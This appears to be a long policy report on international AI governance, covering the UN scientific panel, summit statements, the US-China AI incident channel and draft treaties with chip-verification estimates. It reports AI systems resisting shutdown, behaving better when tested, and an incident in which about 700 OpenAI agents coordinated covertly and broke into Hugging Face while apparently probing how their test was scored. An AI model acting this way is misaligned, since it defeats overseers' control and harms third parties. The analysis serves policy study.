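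The safety institutes' names have changed along with the politics. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the institutes' network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its daily work changed less than the new name suggests, since it had focused on measurement from the start. But the new name commits members only to studying AI, not to acting on what they find, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

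### How the UN chose its panel

In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, governments promised a scientific panel on AI. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance by adopting, without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

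This time the United States demanded a vote. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted for the appointments, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies supported it.

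### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa sums up its conclusions: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

AI development is highly concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91 per cent of all these models. At several points in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips and the machines that print them, a single company holds at least 80 per cent of the market.

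The panel treats this concentration mainly as a danger to democracy and to countries that depend on foreign technology. But it also has an advantage for restraint, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90 per cent of the counted computing power. The other 191 members of the UN could do little to contribute to such an agreement or to force one.

The panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test, so a good result may not reflect how they behave otherwise. Asking a model to explain its reasoning helps only if the explanation is accurate.

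These experiments show that such behaviour can happen, often in situations researchers designed to provoke it. They do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. The panel did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it warned that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control might lead to one. The break-in by OpenAI's agents later in July made that warning less hypothetical.

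The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from ethical codes to binding laws, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. Some are not assessed at all, and others are assessed only by inputs, such as the number of training courses. A government choosing between rules therefore has almost no evidence to compare them, though an untested rule may still be a good one. The panel calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may get it wrong if they act now but may be too late if they wait for proof.

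The 40 members broadly agreed with the text, though none had to endorse every point. They left out military uses because the Assembly had confined both the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI. The UN's main scientific work on AI therefore excludes autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological danger that involves armed forces.

### Two reports with one chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned as host of the Bletchley summit. The two projects overlap a good deal.

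| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all civilian AI |
| Authors | About 100 experts under Bengio | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Role of governments | About 30, with the EU, UN and OECD, nominate advisers | They vote on the members but do not approve the text |
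| Publication | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between | Yearly, with short briefs on pressing subjects |
| Staff | British AI Security Institute | UN secretariat, with money from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund |

The arrangement resembles one that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended, but the UN panel is close to what Carnegie advised against, since scientists run it and it works to a yearly deadline. Carnegie wanted a broad UN assessment that took several years and reflected many countries' priorities, alongside a faster, narrower report on advanced AI by independent scientists. It warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might weaken the material on risk and still not win the acceptance that comes from involving every government.

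The material on risk has survived so far, including blunt passages on control. But the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma, and Bengio helped lead both, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings. A sceptical government could reasonably treat them as one body of opinion.

The older report also lacks secure support. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide its secretariat only until the participating countries found it a permanent international home. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second full edition after backing the first.

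### Independence or acceptance

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments are more likely to accept such a panel's findings if they helped shape them, but that the findings become less credible the more governments shape them.

Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's elaborate procedures, governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary, while scientists keep charge of the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. But each cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter.

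AI moves too quickly for that. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. It would grow three- to eightfold in one year, so a yearly report goes out of date too.

The panel was made independent partly for speed and partly because richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominating its members. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open. Oweke's side lost part of that argument, which may colour his account, but the resolution does lack a settled procedure. A government that dislikes a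 finding can therefore attack the way the panel reached it.

Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that few others have, since companies build nearly all the leading systems. Member states also tried to limit the involvement of the UN's competing agencies, and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

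### Access and the Geneva dialogue

For many developing countries, being left out is the more pressing danger. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national strategy. People use more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test their models in only a small fraction of them. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries' bloc before the vote on the panel, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping the rules.

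However, access can deepen dependence. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the UN recognises the concentration of power in AI but promotes a kind of access that entrenches it. If a ministry runs its services on a foreign company's model and cloud, the company can raise the price or cut off access. The panel warns that countries may gain access while losing practical control. Yet its suggestions include cheaper access to companies' models and free computing credits, which are the quickest help available but also create this dependence.

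Models that anyone can download avoid this because nobody can take them back, but that also means nobody can stop a criminal from removing their safeguards. Providing access here conflicts directly with preventing catastrophe, and no summit has settled which should take priority as these models become more capable.

Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026) previewed it as a major UN summit. The UN panel's report, sent to all 193 member states the week before, gave participants a common starting point. Under the Dialogue's terms, its two chairs write a summary and no agreement is negotiated, so participants took on no new obligations. They could not set limits on frontier AI, give inspectors a right of entry or discuss military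 systems.

Such a meeting can still prepare an agreement by showing where governments already think alike. Countries with no AI company and no invitation to the smaller meetings can also be heard there. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. It will have the panel's next annual report to work from.

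### After an accident

Most of this effort goes into preventing accidents. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments have prepared far too little for what happens when prevention fails.

The companies' policies are fairly detailed up to that point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability, test for them and specify stronger safeguards at each level. They name the people who decide and the documents those people need, and they monitor models after release. But these arrangements are internal and treat each kind of hazard separately.

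Mengesha gives examples that fall between the categories. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. There is no shared vocabulary for describing such an event and no agreed order for alerting people. Each company would also have to guess what the others would do, and some of the most important conversations would happen for the first time during the crisis.

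Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear authorities grade accidents on a common scale, so officials in different countries immediately understand how bad one is. Both systems developed from long experience, but Mengesha doubts that AI will allow decades of learning from accidents.

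The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. For instance, a developer's plan might rely on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, while the provider's plan allowed a day for legal review. The two companies would discover the mismatch before an emergency. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

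Companies have reasons to resist, because preparation is a public good that they would have to pay for and a vague plan leaves them freer to bargain with regulators. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies for AI, and Mengesha also points to experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points, in which people cooperated much less when they did not know where the threshold was.

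Mengesha's paper is one author's argument, not an audit of how companies would behave in an emergency, and some companies may have private plans. Mengesha also admits that a registry could fill up with plans that nobody can or will carry out. The registry's great merit is that the information it requires is relatively safe to share. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, teams took more risks when they knew how close their rivals were, but a company can explain whom it would call after an accident without revealing how good its next model is.

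Mengesha does not expect a global registry soon and would start with a single country, two governments or a group of laboratories. If these first participants used compatible procedures, they could link them later.

### Whether many forums help

Small beginnings of this sort would add to many existing efforts. Besides the bodies described above, these include standards committees, an industry forum, conferences in Shanghai and Moscow, and the talks on AI that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026. Rhodes and Kemp would call this a regime complex. Defenders of such arrangements think they offer several chances of agreement, while critics think they let a state choose the least demanding forum.

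The record gives the defenders some support. China signed the summit statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' statement in Seoul. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed a year later in New Delhi. It also stayed in the testing network while voting against the UN panel, which went ahead because the General Assembly decides by majority. If all work on AI had depended on a single body that needed everyone's consent, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, one government could have stopped the testing, the science and the diplomacy.

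Additional forums help most when they fail for different reasons. If five forums each had a 20 per cent chance of producing a binding limit on frontier AI, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67 per cent. If every attempt depended on whether the United States would accept any limit at all, the chance would still be only 20 per cent. The American position has been consistent enough across these meetings to make the lower figure more realistic.

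Critics can point to how the summit texts weakened. Governments acknowledged possible catastrophe at Bletchley and promised to work on thresholds in Seoul. Three times as many signed in New Delhi, but they committed to much less. Companies could also make weaker commitments. In Seoul they had promised to withhold a model that was too dangerous, while those that made new commitments in New Delhi promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. A government or company can now accept no limits and still truthfully say that it takes part in international work on AI.

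The number of forums may not have caused the decline, since the change of government in Washington and the hosts' wish for investment would probably have weakened the texts of a single series of summits just as much. The burden on small countries is more clearly a result of the number of forums. Drezner argued in 2009 that overlapping institutions favour powerful states, which can afford to send experts to all of them and can move a subject to another when they are losing. A foreign ministry with one official for all digital matters has to choose between forums, and with 118 countries absent, it seems that many have not managed to take part in even one.

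The UN panel describes the existing venues as partial and ad hoc, and considers a permanent UN platform a promising addition. The panel has an obvious interest in recommending a UN platform, though it proposes this as a complement to the other venues. Mengesha would rather keep many bodies and make their procedures compatible. That approach seems good enough for testing methods and scientific evidence, because a useful test spreads even if not everyone attended the meeting. But a promise to slow down protects people only if the few governments and companies able to build the most dangerous systems all make it, and they have yet to do so in any of these forums.

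## The US–China AI channel and proposals for a binding treaty

The United States and China have most of the world's known AI computing power, so they could slow frontier AI without waiting for other UN members. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss AI and warn each other of accidents. Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further by limiting training and having inspectors check compliance.

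### Two texts with two names

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the talks covered AI risk and safety. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, whereas the Americans wanted to manage a security risk. The governments held no second round, but Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

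Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
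| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence" ("SI"), so "SI" in the American text includes ordinary AI as well as the superhuman kind that campaigners want to prohibit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in wording is harmless while both governments take "SI" to include ordinary AI, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the model involved was not super-intelligent.

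The US–China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead those talks, set it up and held a first session in September. They meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither is an AI specialist, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the work on AI accidents.

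Both governments also have to coordinate many agencies on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, security services and other bodies with an interest in the subject, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to run it. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a set of overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty.

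### What came of the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted each to be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists as possible subjects for the talks (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

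Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no details.

The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Bessent did not define "major", and an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds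 is arguably "involved".

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting of the dialogue for 27 November. No account of its results seems to have appeared by early December, and the meeting may not have taken place. The Shenzhen summit is therefore the only November event with a known outcome, and it did not settle how the channel would work.

### Scientists who talked first

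Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts began before the official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have led a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant says the context is "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and that swings in the political relationship have always slowed the dialogue down. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had joined private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

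The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together senior computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award. They met near Oxford in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In Venice, in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to have an authority in each country register AI systems and receive reports of incidents.

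The 2026 channel resembles the Venice proposal, but this does not prove that the scientists caused it. Officials could have got the idea from nuclear hotlines, and the July break-in gave them a much more urgent reason to act. The meetings probably contributed less to the idea than to preparing a group of people who knew each other and had worked out which subjects were manageable. A Tsinghua expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and favours narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety tests, exercises with simulated accidents, common definitions and a way to communicate about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) likewise argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

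### What a warning channel needs

A government can pass on a warning about an AI accident only if it receives one. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report accidents. California's 2025 law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Since November 2025, China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents have given most network operators about four hours to report a serious one. But those rules mainly apply to organisations whose own systems are affected, and the operator of an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers may not realise it has anything to report.

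The governments then need a threshold for sending an alert. If every faulty model triggered one, officials would soon ignore the alerts, but waiting for mass deaths would make the warning too late to help. The asteroid network avoided this problem by setting its numerical thresholds years in advance. For AI, the trigger might be an event instead of a probability, such as a model accessing another organisation's computers without permission or continuing to run after its developer has tried to stop it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not include a threshold. The statements also omit who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

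Staffing matters because earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have failed when one side would not answer. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. An AI channel needs named officials on duty at all hours. They need deputies, engineers on call, and permission to answer before their leaders have agreed on a position.

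The other obstacle is secrecy. A useful alert would give the time, the kind of system, the computers affected, whether the incident is over and how to recognise the traffic. It need not include the model or its training methods. The flaw that let an agent in is harder to share, because the recipient could use it in its own attacks until somebody repairs it. Until a repair is ready, the sender could withhold the technical details and tell the other side only which software to disconnect.

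### The July break-in as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it and moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

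Suppose the US–China channel had existed that month. What Beijing learned would have depended on the rule.

| Rule | When Beijing would have heard |
|---|---|
| Report only deaths or serious physical damage | Never |
| Report any break-in by a model within 24 hours of the developer finding out | By 21 July |
| Report it after the developer has used California's 15 days to tell the authorities | As late as 4 August |
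| Answer questions from the other government | Question on 16 July, reliable answer from 20 July |

Even the strictest of these rules would not have produced a warning until eight days after the attack ended. California's law might not have produced one, because it counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The agents' behaviour could have qualified under another clause if they had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe. The US government might also have regarded the incident as domestic because both companies are American, although Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face.

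The example shows why a channel should carry questions as well as alerts. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have wanted to know on the first day whether the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche raises this danger in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. To answer honestly, an American official would have had to say that no company had yet recognised the agents as its own, and Beijing might have thought this evasive. A standing rule requiring developers to search their logs within hours of a query would have helped more than a faster telephone line.

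A government could also launch a cyberattack and use the channel to blame it on runaway agents. The other side would want evidence, such as the agents' logs or a report like METR's from outside investigators. Neither government has offered to share such records.

### Two draft treaties

A US–China AI channel deals with accidents after they start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would prevent the most dangerous accidents by stopping the work that leads to superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and outlines a "conditional" treaty that would stop the work only if tests showed unacceptable risk.

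| | MIRI's draft | Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | No training above 10^24 operations; monitoring from 10^22; a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer | Development above a computing threshold needs audits of the model, its security and the company's management |
| Who inspects | A technical body run by the member states, led by the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
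| What happens to violators | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or destruction of the facilities | The institutes can order a pause; penalties are much less developed |
| States outside | No AI chips from members, and the same measures if they pursue superintelligence | Incentives to join |

An "operation" here is one addition or multiplication, and the number needed to train a model roughly indicates how capable it will be. Outside estimates put the training of the 2023 model GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times MIRI's limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better one at that scale.

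The treaties differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under the conditional treaty, a developer may continue until auditors find a serious danger. This would sacrifice fewer benefits and be easier for governments to accept, but it relies on tests, and some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem by forbidding large training runs regardless of test results, but if the danger turned out to be small or distant, people would have given up better medicines and many other benefits unnecessarily.

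The conditional treaty also has a practical gap, because China does not belong to the existing network of institutes. China would have to join, or the two sides would have to recognise each other's tests. Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that could become the first part of a conditional treaty without anyone having to sign the rest.

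The most contentious provision of MIRI's draft treaty allows the use of force against violators. This follows from the draft's premise, since a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to kill everyone would not consider a fine sufficient. But a government that does not share the premise would see an attack on its data centres as an act of war. If the violator had nuclear weapons, enforcement could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The threat is also least credible against China and the United States, the two states whose compliance matters most.

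### Counting the chips

A limit on AI training is only worth having if outsiders can check that it is being followed. Computing power is the easiest part of AI to check, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to complete such a run. To finish in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), a developer would need about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 40 megawatts. A building that uses that much electricity has large transformers and cooling plant, and is difficult to hide from satellites and power companies.

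About 290 chips, drawing 0.4 megawatts, would be enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, and they could fit into an ordinary office building. This explains why the draft would also make owners place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen of the example's chips would need about five years to reach the limit.

Inspectors would record each chip's serial number at the factory, track the chip to a declared data centre and later check that it was still there. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them, an inspector who looked for 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only 290, the inspector would have to look for more than 10,000 for the same chance.

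No register exists for the chips already in use, and some are unaccounted for. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. A hidden stock loses value as its chips wear out and newer ones get faster, but it could be dangerous in a treaty's first years.

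### Inspecting the work and protecting witnesses

Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for, because a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then take fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and repeat small parts of the recorded training to check that the fingerprints matched. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest cheating.

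The inspectors would not have to take the model away, which helps protect secrets. But both governments would have to trust the chips that store the fingerprints and the computers that repeat the training, and most chips now in use cannot store fingerprints securely. A cruder method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a very large model together.

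Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten sources of evidence, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records, inspections and whistleblowers, and recommends combining them because a state can evade any single one. Like nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors would learn more from a contradiction between two sources than from either source alone.

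Whistleblowers are especially important for detecting secret research, since satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. If a secret project employed 100 people, and each had a 3 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 95 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would be under 10 per cent. People who share loyalties or fears do not decide independently, so the true figures would be lower. A treaty can make reports more likely by offering witnesses asylum, money and a way to contact inspectors directly. These offers would work better in California than in a closed military laboratory. The Soviet germ programme was huge, yet it produced no senior defector for well over a decade.

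### How a limit wears out

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about an eighth as many.

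| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^23 | 57 |

After six years, a developer could build the forbidden model with far less computing than the treaty forbids. The table may be too pessimistic, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the improvement appears only in very large training runs and that progress at smaller scales has been considerably slower. A treaty that prevented large runs might therefore also slow the discovery of better methods.

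Inspectors could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. MIRI would ban the research itself. That would close the gap in theory, but with a serious drawback, since governments would have to decide which mathematics scientists may publish. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further on particular tasks or by giving it more computing time to answer, so a limit would have to cover those methods too.

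Developers could also evade a treaty's computing limit by spreading a training run across many small sites. Nineteen groups of 16 chips, each small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring, could together reach its limit in about 100 days if they worked without losses. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on up to 112 chips spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. Such networks are still slower and less reliable than a single data centre. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would need about 1,800 of these small groups, and keeping that many owners quiet would be very difficult. Scattered computing is therefore a serious threat to a low limit but much less of a threat to a high one, at least until the algorithms improve.

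### The case against a treaty

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, set out the main objections in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argued that governments would not give up such a useful technology, that some would sign a treaty and cheat, and that an authority able to stop them would need powers of surveillance and force that would themselves endanger humanity. He preferred continued talks between countries, professional standards and existing law. In 2025 he told Congress that even American states should hold off on new AI laws.

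US policy in 2026 has mostly matched his position. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said the next day that the two countries could establish safeguards together, but repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". He had also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These remarks, which are compatible if he means safeguards that do not slow American companies, rule out both draft treaties.

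China sounds more willing. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), and his ministry wants the UN to have a central role. But Beijing has not offered to limit its own training runs or admit inspectors, and it risks little by calling for rules that the United States is certain to refuse.

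Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Supporters can answer that political positions change faster than people expect. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and put inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory. Those missiles were easier to limit by treaty than AI would be, though, because both sides could count them and neither expected medical or commercial benefits from them.

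The strength of the objection about cheating depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. Suppose keeping a treaty is worth 4 to a state and getting caught breaking it is worth 1. If a successful secret project is worth 5, any chance of detection above 25 per cent makes cheating worse on average than complying. If success is worth 20, because the winner would dominate the world, the chance must exceed about 84 per cent. If superintelligence would kill its makers too, nobody who understood this would cheat. Fairly weak inspections would therefore be enough for governments that think the technology is moderately useful or certainly fatal, while a government that expects to win the race and survive would be the hardest to hold to a treaty.

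Thierer's fear of surveillance is weakest when the limit on training is high, because inspectors can watch a few hundred very large data centres and leave everyone else alone. The fear is much better founded at lower limits. A treaty that had to track groups of 57 chips would reach into universities and small companies, and a ban on research would reach further still. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to prefer a high limit than to have no limit now. A high limit may not remain enforceable for long, which is a reason to use the time it gains.

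Washington is meanwhile making it harder to count chips in the future. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions may preserve the American lead for a while, but Bessent acknowledges that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own. As long as nearly all the best chips come from a few factories outside China, a treaty could start with records that the United States and its allies can collect themselves. If China replaces those chips with its own, inspectors will have to count chips inside Chinese factories, which will require Beijing's permission.
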